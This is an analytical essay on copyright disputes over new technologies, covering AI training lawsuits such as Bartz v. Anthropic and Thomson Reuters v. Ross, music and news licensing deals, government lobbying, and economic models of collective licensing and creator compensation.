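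The best-known evidence on timing comes from Rosenblatt and Singer, whose six timelines run from a technology's arrival as a mass medium for music to the last significant legal change. Edison recorded sound in 1877, for example, but they start that timeline in 1901, when manufacturers could produce cylinders and discs in volume. They start the cassette timeline in 1966, three years after Philips introduced the format, because that's when labels began selling albums on cassette and Philips sold a recorder with a built-in radio. They don't count failed bills as legal changes.

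The next table adds photocopying from the Copyright Clearance Center article, which uses the same approach. It also shows the longest span possible for each technology by 2026, and the span when measured only to the first major license.

| Technology | Clock starts | Last legal change | Span in years | Longest possible span by 2026 | First major license | Years to that license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
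| Phonograph records | 1901 | 1971, copyright in recordings | 70 | 125 | 1909, for songs | 8 |
| Radio | 1924, national network | 1995, digital performance right | 71 | 102 | About 1931, for songs | 7 |
| Photocopying | 1959, Xerox machine | 1995, Texaco ruling | 36 | 67 | 1978 | 19 |
| Home taping | 1966 | 1984, Betamax ruling | 18 | 60 | None | None |
| Digital files | 1999, Napster | 2011, ruling on online storage | 12 | 27 | 2003, Apple's store | 4 |
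| On-demand streaming | 2001, first licensed services | 2018, Music Modernization Act | 17 | 25 | 2002, Rhapsody | 1 |
| User uploads | 2005, YouTube | 2013, Viacom ruling | 8 | 21 | 2006, Warner | 1 |

Rosenblatt and Singer see a rough but clear pattern of shrinking timelines. They think one reason is that owners stop pushing for new laws once their income moves to a newer technology. By the time of the Betamax ruling, for example, the music and electronics industries had introduced the CD, which people couldn't record on at first and which later drew listeners away from cassettes. That explanation makes sense, but it means some of these disputes ended because owners had lost interest, not because the law had adapted to the technology.

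Disputes over newer technologies look shorter partly because they have had less time to run. A service that opened in 2005 can't have a 70-year dispute until 2075. If Congress changed the rules for user uploads in 2030, YouTube's span would grow from 8 years to 25.

The length of each span also depends heavily on the dates chosen. The span for streaming starts in 2001, although few people used the early services. Starting it in 2011, when Spotify reached the United States, would cut it from 17 years to 7. Ending the span for radio in 1925, when a court decided that stations needed permission to broadcast songs, would make it one year. Ending it in 2018, when Congress extended the digital right to older recordings, would make it 94. Rosenblatt and Singer themselves note that the span for user uploads would be at least 14 years in Europe, where the main law passed in 2019.

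Counting only the years until the first major license shortens the timeline most for the oldest technologies. In the original figures, the average falls from about 70 years for records and radio to about 12 for the three internet technologies. In the recalculated figures, it falls from 7.5 years to 2. The proportional decline is still large, at 73 percent instead of 83 percent, but the acceleration is no longer steady. Photocopying took longer than either records or radio, and home taping never got a license.

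The recalculation has weaknesses. The early licenses were for songs, while the original end dates for records and radio concern rights in recordings. Warner was only one label. Many companies didn't buy a photocopying license until after the Texaco ruling, and using that later date would put photocopying back at 36 years. Rhapsody's founders wanted licenses from the beginning, so its one year measures the length of negotiations rather than of a fight.

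The right-hand column indicates when owners might first receive substantial payments. The law will probably take much longer to stop changing, and the original spans indicate how long.

### The cases that nobody counts

Almost all of these disputes are American, and many involve the same organizations. Record labels or music publishers appear in nine of the sixteen rows. The disputes also affected one another. The Betamax ruling shaped the talks over digital tape and the defense in Napster, so the three disputes aren't independent tests. Anyone who codes a dispute after learning how it ended may also notice the winning side's strengths more easily.

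Another problem is that a license can be the reason a dispute is remembered. Wu describes nine schemes in the US copyright statute that manage competition between industries. Besides the licenses for cable, internet radio and recorded songs, they include arrangements for jukeboxes, public broadcasting and satellite television. A researcher who starts from this list will find many disputes that ended in a license, because the license is often what put them in the statute. The list leaves out the Google Books dispute, which ended without one. The licenses on the list also don't always require payment. One lets satellite companies carry local television stations for free, as long as they carry every station in that market.

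Rosenblatt and Singer's timelines also leave out technologies that never caused a fight. The CD transformed the music business, but labels helped to design and promote it. Philips, which developed it with Sony, owned a major group of record labels, and Sony had a joint venture with another label. The timelines omit the CD because it raised no important new copyright questions. That's reasonable for a study of how the law changes, but a study of how incumbents respond to new technology would have to include it.

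Inventions that owners stopped before the public heard of them are just as hard to find. Leaving out these early shutdowns makes licensing look more likely than it is. Resistance also looks more common than it is because the friendly cases are missing. Without a count of both, we can't tell which way the list is biased overall.

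## Are copyright owners repeating the pattern with generative AI?

Copyright owners are suing AI companies, selling them licenses and lobbying governments at the same time. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites counts of 97 US lawsuits by late March 2026 and about 280 licensing deals. Owners filed eight new suits in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

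### Where the copying happens

Suppose an AI company wants its chatbot to write songs. The company gets the lyrics of "The Ferry Home" by buying a songbook, scraping a website or downloading a pirated collection. It makes more copies while preparing the training data and training the model, a process that adjusts the model's numbers to make it better at predicting the next word. The finished model can sometimes reproduce text that appeared often in its training data, even though it doesn't store the lyrics as a file. If it prints the lyrics when a user asks for them, it makes another copy.

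Each step raises a different legal claim. Dora can object to how the company got the lyrics, to its use of them in training, or to the copy that appeared on the user's screen. She can't object to a new song merely because it sounds like her work, since copyright doesn't protect a style. Record labels have even less protection against imitation, because American law lets anyone imitate a recording as long as they don't copy the recorded sounds themselves. Labels suing a music generator therefore have to rely heavily on the training copies, even if they are mostly worried about competition from the songs it produces.

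In the oldest music case against the AI company Anthropic, Universal's publishing arm, Concord and ABKCO make separate claims about training and outputs. They asked for a ruling that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs both by training its chatbot Claude on them and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that training is fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports.

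The judge hadn't ruled by early November. At an October hearing, she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

### Two wins for AI companies in one week

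In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies on training, two days apart and for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books. Judge William Alsup thought training Claude on them was highly transformative, because the model learned from the books to produce new text. The authors hadn't claimed that Claude's answers copied their work. They worried that Claude would help people write competing books, but Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

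Alsup looked separately at how Anthropic got its copies. The company had bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which he considered fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy it owned. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library. He ruled that the downloading was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of those books.

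In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models, and he didn't treat Meta's use of pirate libraries as decisive. Like Alsup, he considered the training highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had paid too little attention to competition. A model can quickly and cheaply produce enormous numbers of books, which could reduce sales of human-written ones even if it copies none of them. Chhabria thought this "market dilution" would often make unlicensed training illegal. Meta won because these authors had barely raised the argument and offered no useful evidence for it.

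*Kadrey* is therefore a weak precedent for AI companies, since it bound only those 13 authors and told the next plaintiffs what to prove.

### The first appeals ruling

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for a copyright owner, Thomson Reuters. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the ruling as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use.

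Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. A startup called Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from opinions. According to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labeled from "great" to "irrelevant." The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and Ross trained its program on the memos. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes.

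Ross's program only returned passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, so users never saw the headnotes. Ross still lost, because the judges decided that it had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two services, and some law firms had switched.

Ross's program was not generative AI, and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." A company that trains a general chatbot on novels can argue that it isn't trying to replace any particular novel, but it can no longer safely assume that training is fair use whenever the outputs contain no copied text. The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but most of the big generative AI suits are in California and New York.

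The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, responded to the ruling with *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the wording would give the owner control of the idea itself. The doctrine arguably applies to a one-sentence statement of a legal rule.

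This dispute also fits the joint-profit condition well. Ross had asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross shut down in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search tool on the headnotes.

### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

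Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library. He then let the authors represent everyone who owned the copyright to an eligible book in it, a group that eventually covered about 482,000 works. Anthropic would have owed between about $360 million, at the statutory minimum of $750 per work, and about $72 billion, at the maximum for willful infringement, so it had a strong reason to avoid a jury. The two sides announced a deal about two months after the ruling.

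Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees. A new judge approved the settlement in July 2026, and owners had claimed about 91 percent of the books by then, according to AP (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected objections that the amount was too small.

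The $3,000 settles a piracy claim, although people sometimes describe it as the price of training on a book. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it gives Anthropic no permission for future training. It also leaves owners free to sue over Claude's outputs and requires the company to destroy the pirated files. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company could buy a used copy of the same book for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without paying the author.

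The settlement shows that how a company gets its copies can matter as much as what it does with them. Other copyright owners have noticed this, and when Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic on August 28, 2026, they began with claims about the same pirate downloads, since song lyrics also appear in books. They also named two of Anthropic's founders as defendants, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026).

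### The fair use argument and the owners' reply

AI companies argue that a model learns general patterns from works and doesn't deliver the works themselves to readers. *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that Suno, which makes a music generator, admits it showed its program millions of recordings but says it did so to derive statistical information from them. On this view, training resembles Google's book scanning, which copied whole books for a purpose that didn't replace them. Generated songs and stories may compete with existing ones, but so do songs by people who grew up listening to the radio, and copyright has never protected anyone from that kind of competition.

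The companies also object that counting lost license fees as harm is circular, because the owner has lost a fee only if the user should have paid one, which is what the owner is trying to prove. Both Alsup and Chhabria accepted that objection.

*Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle* (Cooke, 2026) summarizes the owners' reply, which music trade groups gave in a brief supporting the authors and newspapers suing OpenAI. The groups rely on a 2023 Supreme Court ruling about a portrait by Andy Warhol. They interpret it as requiring judges to ask whether a new use serves a purpose like the original's, and they want judges to consider the purpose of copying each particular work. They argue that a company copies bluegrass to generate substitutes that sound like bluegrass, not to teach a model about music in general.

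In the Ross appeal, two of these groups also argued that AI songs "dilute royalty pools." Streaming services divide a pool of money according to how often people play each track, so every play of an AI song can reduce the payment for a human one. Music Business Worldwide reports that the streaming service Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. But Deezer said in October 2026 that such tracks make up only 1 to 3 percent of streams. It also found that up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudulent streams still take money from musicians if a service fails to catch them, but they don't show that listeners prefer AI music.

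The two sides disagree most about which kinds of harm count. Chhabria thinks competition from new, noninfringing works counts. If it does, owners need evidence of lost sales, which will probably be stronger for stock music or simple genre fiction than for a famous novelist. If lost training fees count, owners need evidence of a working market for training licenses. The trial judge in the Ross case, Stephanos Bibas, accepted harm to a potential market for AI training data in his 2025 ruling.

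Licensing deals therefore help owners in court, much as the Copyright Clearance Center's license helped journal publishers against Texaco. Owners and AI companies have signed about 280 deals, so it's hard to argue that licensing is impossible. It's still reasonable to argue that AI companies can't license every work, because a deal with one large publisher is much easier to arrange than deals with a million bloggers.

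### Music companies as plaintiffs and sellers

The three major record companies sued Suno and its competitor Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. By November 2026 the three groups had made different choices:

| Group | Suno | Udio | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing | License | Publishing arm suing since 2023 |
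| Warner | License | License | Publishing arm suing since August 2026 |
| Sony | Suing | Suing | Publishing arm suing since August 2026 |

The companies have announced some of the terms but not the prices. Udio would stop letting users download their songs and would open a licensed subscription service with Universal, in which songs stay on the platform. Suno would replace its models with licensed ones in 2026. Free users could no longer download songs, paying users would have a download limit, and Warner's artists could decide whether Suno may use their names and voices.

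The Udio restrictions protect Universal's existing income. Songs can't leave Udio, so Universal can collect a fee without adding to the competition for streams on Spotify. Suno's paying users can still take songs elsewhere, which may explain why Universal continues to sue Suno. That's what the joint-profit condition predicts, but Warner accepted a deal with Suno despite having a similar business. Warner may have expected smaller losses, or wanted money and influence over the product sooner.

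Suno's deal with Warner didn't satisfy the other labels. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony filed a new suit in September 2026, claiming that Suno had indirectly trained its v6 models on unlicensed music. The suit covers 60,202 recordings, more than 100 times as many as the first suit. If a court counted each recording as a separate work and found willful infringement of all of them, the maximum award would be about $9 billion.

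In its answer, Suno claims fair use and accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights. It also admits that it took training audio from YouTube with a downloading program. As in *Bartz*, Suno could conceivably win on training and still have to defend how it got its copies. On October 30, Suno asked the court to pause the new case until a ruling on fair use in the first one, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Sony has filed a second suit in New York against an AI music company, apparently Udio, over thousands more recordings (Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

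The publishing arms of all three major music companies have sued Anthropic. Besides the 499-song case, Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed a suit in January 2026 over more than 20,000 works, seeking over $3 billion. BMG and Round Hill Music have also sued. A judge dismissed the 20,000-song suit in November but let the publishers file a revised complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

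Sony and Warner's August suit against Anthropic covers "tens of thousands" of compositions. The companies want up to $150,000 for each work, and up to $25,000 each time Anthropic allegedly removed details such as the author's name or the copyright notice. The second demand may now be harder to win because in September a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding model. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) explains that Anthropic is citing the decision in the 499-song case.

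The publishers also want Anthropic to destroy the infringing copies and explain what it trained Claude on. The demand for destruction could be a bargaining tactic, since it gives them something to trade that a claim for money alone wouldn't.

Deals with labels don't settle everyone else's claims. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans warn in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) that such agreements don't show where all the training data came from or whether musicians consented. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union behind the 1942 recording ban, sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlement money, according to Tech Times (*Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money*, 2026).

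### News publishers on both sides

News publishers started making deals early. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023. The *New York Times* also considered a deal with OpenAI but sued it and Microsoft that December.

Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, tracks both kinds of news for the trade magazine Press Gazette. Her summary of recent developments from November 2, 2026, names 12 individual news companies. Adding two deals reported elsewhere, the *New York Times*'s with Amazon and USA Today Co's with Perplexity, they divide as follows:

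- **Sued and signed (5):** the *New York Times*, News Corp, CNN, USA Today Co and the Brazilian newspaper *Folha*
- **Signed only (4):** Reach, Nine Entertainment, the Indian Express Group and Bennett, Coleman and Co, which publishes the *Times of India*
- **Sued only (3):** the *Seattle Times*, *Newsday* and Editorial Perfil of Argentina

This sample covers only recent news and leaves out companies that sued as part of an unnamed group. Some companies counted as having only sued or only made deals may have done the other earlier. Counting every company would greatly increase the number of plaintiffs, because more than 30 local newspaper companies, which together own 400 titles, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

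Most of the companies that have both sued and licensed AI firms sued one firm and licensed another. CNN sued the AI search company Perplexity and signed with Google. News Corp has deals with OpenAI and Meta but is suing Perplexity and the browser maker Brave. Suing unlicensed users is a sensible way to protect the value of a license, since OpenAI has less reason to pay for articles that its competitors use for free. Only *Folha* sued and then signed with the same company, OpenAI.

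Jurcys and Fenwick write that some major owners who sued were "unwilling or unable" to reach voluntary agreements. A publisher may sue because it wants more than an AI company will pay, or because no AI company has made it an offer. To tell which is more common, we'd need to know who received offers and how large they were, which a list of signed deals doesn't show.

Some reported prices are available:

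| Seller | Buyer | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years | New and archived articles |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Content for Meta's AI products |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Content for training, and for summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa |
| Associated Press | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Part of its archive, for training |
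| *Folha* | OpenAI | Not disclosed | An agreement that also ended a lawsuit |

OpenAI's deals in India could be worth about $5 million a year to Bennett, Coleman and $3 million to the Indian Express Group.

These prices are a poor guide to what training alone is worth, because many of the deals also cover new articles that a chatbot can quote or summarize. A company that wants to answer questions about this morning's news needs new articles every day, so a publisher can withhold something valuable. The publisher has less to withhold if the company has already trained on its archive. In that case, payment for old articles may mostly buy protection from lawsuits, or cleaner copies than the company could get from the web.

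### Lobbying in four places

In the United States, AI companies have the president's support. Donald Trump said in 2025 that paying for everything an AI model is trained on was "not doable." According to Jurcys and Fenwick, his March 2026 recommendations to Congress took the position that training is fair use but left the question to the courts, and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing. A bipartisan Senate bill from 2025 would instead make AI companies liable for using copyrighted works without explicit consent.

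The Justice Department has also told the judge in the OpenAI case that a ruling against fair use would "severely hamper" progress. According to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, Ross also pointed the appeals court to a Justice Department statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't help Ross. Ross still lost, so the government's support can help AI companies but doesn't guarantee that they win.

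Britain's government had favored letting companies train AI on any work whose owner hadn't opted out. More than 1,000 musicians protested with a silent album in 2025, and the government backed away from the plan in March 2026. Copyright owners had fought to keep the existing law, so this was a success for them.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive already lets companies copy works for data analysis unless the owner opts out. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Critics say these rules do little for individual creators. In January 2026, members of the European Parliament pushed for a presumption that a company had used protected works, which the company could rebut by being transparent about its data. Owners had gained a stronger argument in November 2025, when a German court ruled that OpenAI infringed copyright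 because its models had memorized song lyrics and could reproduce them.

The Australian government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. In July 2026, AI companies proposed a fund for creative workers, and Anthropic was pushing for the right to train its models in Australia (So, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*, 2026). That month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that using Australian work without giving the artist control over it, including its price, was "theft." By September, however, leaked proposals showed that his government was considering ways to allow training on local content (Information Age, *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed*, 2026).

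The options reportedly included legal protection for AI companies that paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creative industries, understood that the government was also considering a compulsory license and extended collective licensing. The News Media Alliance (2026) and other groups objected in an October letter to Albanese that these plans would let companies take work without permission and destroy the developing market for voluntary licenses.

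In 1909 a compulsory license gave American music publishers a payment they didn't have, but one in Australia would take away a veto that owners already have. It's not surprising, then, that AI companies are offering money and owners are resisting. Owners' objections to a fund don't show that they would refuse payment on other terms, and the October letter defends voluntary licensing.

Owners have also campaigned in public. The Australian Recording Industry Association commissioned a poll of 1,524 adults, in which 78 percent wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission and 9 percent wanted to remove it (Laguilles, *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*, 2026). Those figures don't show how many people would accept a compulsory system that paid creators. A former head of Australia's competition regulator prefers negotiation or the courts and warns of a constitutional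 challenge (Australasian Lawyer, *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms*, 2026).

By early December a parliamentary committee had backed payment for creators, and a law firm was exploring a class action against AI companies. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, thinks neither has answered the hard question of who is asked for permission and who is paid.

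### How closely does this match the earlier disputes?

The music companies have followed the earlier pattern. They sued two startups, then two of the three majors licensed at least one of the startups in return for money and control over the product. The first license came 16 months after the first suits, a much shorter gap than for piano rolls or cable.

In news and images, some owners made deals without suing first. The stock-photo company Shutterstock was licensing pictures to OpenAI in 2021, before anyone had sued over generative AI, and the Associated Press signed a licensing deal before the *New York Times* sued. As in many of the earlier disputes, only some owners fought first and settled later.

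Copyright owners have sued and licensed at the same time before. Bertelsmann invested in Napster while its record label, BMG, was among those suing the service, and Warner made a licensing deal with YouTube before Viacom sued it. The difference now is that more companies are doing both. In 2000 the labels were mostly fighting one service at a time, but today a publisher can choose among several rich AI companies, license its work to some and sue the others. It can then use each deal as evidence of a licensing market in its next lawsuit.

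Investors' attitudes have changed too. After Napster, lawsuits made investors wary of unlicensed music startups. Jurcys and Fenwick quote an investor in Suno who said he probably wouldn't have invested if the company had started with label deals, because he thought it needed to build its product without constraints. That strategy makes sense if a startup can grow large enough to afford a settlement before it loses in court, but Ross couldn't afford even the lawsuit.

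The evidence on whether legal clarity leads to deals is mixed. *Bartz* settled about two months after a ruling made clear to both sides which claim was strong and which was weak. Universal and Warner made their music deals without a fair use ruling in their own cases, although the size of the *Bartz* settlement may have influenced them. If appeals courts agree with Alsup, owners of old books and recordings will have much less to sell to a company that buys its copies legally. News publishers would still have new articles to offer, and labels could still offer artists' names and voices.

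## Could licensing work for AI training, and whom would it protect?

The AI deals described so far mostly involve companies with large catalogs. Several proposals would also pay people like Dora, usually by weakening an owner's power to refuse.

### Four ways to pay for training data

| Design | Who gives permission | Who sets the price | Who divides the money | What happens to an owner who refuses |
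|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deal | The owner | The owner and the AI company | The owner, who pays creators what their contracts require | The work stays out of the deal |
| Voluntary collective license | Owners who join a collecting society | The society, often after talks with buyers | The society, under its own rules | The work stays out, and the owner can still sell directly |
| Compulsory license | The law | A legislature, board or court | A society or public body | The owner can't stop the use, only collect the fee |
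| Levy | The law | A legislature or board | A fund, by formula | The owner can't stop the use, unless the law adds an opt-out |

Copyright holders can block training by refusing to license their work only if courts decide training isn't fair use. If courts decide it is, a legislature could still create a compulsory license or a levy, as Congress did when it gave music publishers a fee after they lost in court over piano rolls.

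Collecting societies already offer voluntary licenses for AI training. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses photocopying, offers one that is non-exclusive, so copyright owners who join can still make their own deals (*AI Systems Training License*, 2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* describes others from STIM, a Swedish music society, and Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, but says such licensing is still rare in the European Union.

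The planned British collective licence was meant to help copyright owners who can't negotiate with AI developers themselves. In a survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), 81 percent of respondents said they would join such a licence if it could get them paid, according to News Sniffer's *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid*. The result doesn't show how low a price authors would accept.

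Extended collective licensing falls between a voluntary and a compulsory license. It lets a collecting society license the works of people who never joined, unless they opt out. According to Samuelson, the US Copyright Office proposed a similar scheme for digitized books after the Google Books settlement failed, but most responses were negative. For AI, Wolters Kluwer warns that a license covering only the copies made for training would leave a company liable when its model reproduces a memorized passage.

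Other proposals rely more on the law. A report quoted by PYMNTS, a business news site, recommends "a statutory license with a modest royalty," also called a compulsory license. The legal scholars Pasquale and Sun would combine a levy on AI providers with a simpler way to opt out, according to Sag, another legal scholar, who doubts it would work. *A literature review of “lawful” text and data mining* describes a levy modeled on those many European countries charge for private copying.

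### Samuelson's objections

In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Samuelson's analysis of whether collective licensing for AI training is feasible. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) reports that she considers payments required by law and levies on commercial AI services, and emphasizes "prohibitive transaction costs." These are the costs of finding owners, agreeing on terms and paying them. She had listed her objections in a November 2025 talk, transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026).

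Nearly everyone who has posted something online may have supplied training data, and much of that material has no reliable record of who owns it. Ownership can be unclear even for books. If a 1995 contract let a publisher print and sell a novel but didn't mention AI, the author could claim to have kept the right to license it for training. Someone might have to read every contract to find out who holds that right.

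AI developers also think they need data, not rights. Publishers have the files and authors usually don't, which helps explain why developers make deals with publishers. Samuelson doubts that the Copyright Clearance Center has the rights to license works on the scale developers want, and the Center doesn't have the data either. Outside music, the United States has few other collecting societies.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. It normally bars competitors from agreeing on a price, so publishers and the Authors Guild think they need an exemption to set one together. ASCAP's history suggests that if they got the exemption, the government might eventually control the price.

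Samuelson thinks Congress is too dysfunctional to pass a compulsory license. A class action settlement could create a license without Congress, but the judge's rejection of the Google Books settlement makes her pessimistic about that too. But Nguyen and Porter think class actions may be the best way to establish what they call "fair licensing."

### Dividing a billion dollars

Samuelson's final objection is that sending the owners of billions of works 50 cents each, or even $50, would cost a great deal. To see how much the number of works matters, suppose, with invented figures, that AI companies pay $1 billion a year into a fund, which spends $10 per work to identify the owner and send a payment.

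- **Five billion works of every kind.** Administration would cost $50 billion, or fifty times what the fund collects. Even if administration were free, each work would earn only 20 cents.
- **Five million books.** Administration would cost $50 million, which leaves $190 a book. If the publisher keeps half, the author gets $95.

In the second case, administration takes 5 percent of the money, a realistic share for an established society. PLS, which represents British publishers, keeps a little over 5 percent of what it handles, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*.

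An equal payment for each book favors short ones. The fund could pay by length instead. If the companies had trained on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments a model processes, a novel of 130,000 tokens would earn $13 before costs, and the 400-token lyrics of "The Ferry Home" would earn 4 cents. Sag similarly argues in ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, that "licensing does not scale" because leading models learn from trillions of tokens.

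### The case for collective licensing

Supporters reply that collecting societies exist to solve this problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement during training, calls high transaction costs "a market design problem, not a legal justification" for copying without permission. In *Collective Management*, Gervais and Finlay (2026) consider these societies "uniquely equipped" to help owners earn money from their rights. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such a license, published their paper.

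Stratton (2025) argues in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that licensing professional works is manageable and affordable, unlike licensing the entire internet. In the example above, he is defending something like the fund for 5 million books, while Samuelson's objections are strongest against the fund for 5 billion works. So licensing professionally published works looks feasible to me in principle, though disputed contracts and antitrust law would complicate it. But it would pay nothing to most people whose writing helped train the models, and AI companies would still need fair use or another exception for all other works.

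There's also an economic argument for creators to bargain collectively. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a market in which creators have strong individual rights but face an AI company with great buying power. The company can pay each creator too little to support as much good work as society would want. The most original creators do worst because the company prefers material that represents what many people produce.

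Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that negotiates for all creators and pays each according to what their work contributes. In their model, this removes the underpayment, but they assume the intermediary has full information and acts only in creators' interests. They call it a first step. Samuelson's objections suggest that measuring contributions and finding owners would be much harder in practice.

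### How payment can cost creators their customers

Even a well-run payment system could reduce sales of human work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, November 2026) models this possibility for a website, such as a stock-photo service, that sells creators' pictures alongside pictures from an AI program trained on them.

The site has two creators, one better than the other, and many buyers with different tastes who each buy at most one picture. A human picture suits some buyers better than others, while the AI can match anyone's taste. The site sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. Creators get a fixed share of their own sales and must cover the cost of staying on the site. If they leave, they take their training data with them, and AI pictures bring in no revenue without data from at least one creator.

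Luo and colleagues compare two rules. Without compensation, creators who sell on the site have to supply training data and get nothing from AI sales. With compensation, they can opt out of training, and those who contribute split a share of the AI revenue equally.

The table applies the model's formulas to values from one of the paper's illustrations, scaled to 1,000 buyers and $10 per unit of value. The creators' share is 30 percent.

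| | Without compensation | With compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $52 | $763 |
| Stronger creator's income | $367 | $904 |
| Site's profit | $4,289 | $3,889 |

Without compensation, the weaker creator needs $52 from sales to cover her costs. If the site raised the price of human pictures to $3.60, she would sell only 40, earn $43, and leave with her data. The site therefore keeps the price low enough to preserve her sales.

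With compensation, the artist's share of AI revenue more than covers her costs. The site no longer needs her to make sales, so it raises the price of human pictures, and more buyers choose AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before.

Both creators lose customers but earn more money. Buyers are worse off, because human pictures cost more and the price of an AI picture equals its full value to them. The site also loses in this example, so it wouldn't pay creators for training data unless the law required it. If creators' costs were higher, the site could prefer to pay, because keeping them through sales would become more expensive. If the AI matched the stronger creator's quality, it would take every sale, and each creator would earn $1,050, all of it from training data.

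The result depends on several conditions:

- **AI must be easy to use.** If getting the right picture took effort worth more than about $3.60 to each buyer in this example, the weaker creator would start selling again.
- **Creators must be able to withdraw their data.** If the site could keep using it forever, it would have less reason to protect their sales even without compensation.
- **The payment must cover a creator's costs.** Equal sharing helps a creator whose work adds little to the AI. If the site paid by contribution instead, her share might be too small to keep her on the site.
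- **Both creators must have had customers before AI.** In the model, this requires the stronger creator's quality to be less than about 2.4 times the weaker one's.

The economic model fits a stock-photo site much better than a company that sells a general chatbot. OpenAI, for example, doesn't set the price of novels, so it can't raise that price to push readers toward its own product. The model also takes the quality of creators' work as fixed. Luo and colleagues leave open whether people who live on data payments would keep producing new work.

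### Companies with catalogs and people who make the works

An AI company usually pays whoever owns the catalog. Samuelson observes in her 2026 paper, as Ho and colleagues summarize it, that large publishers may negotiate successfully while individual authors face substantial transaction costs. Authors may receive little from a deal that pays their publisher well, depending on their contracts.

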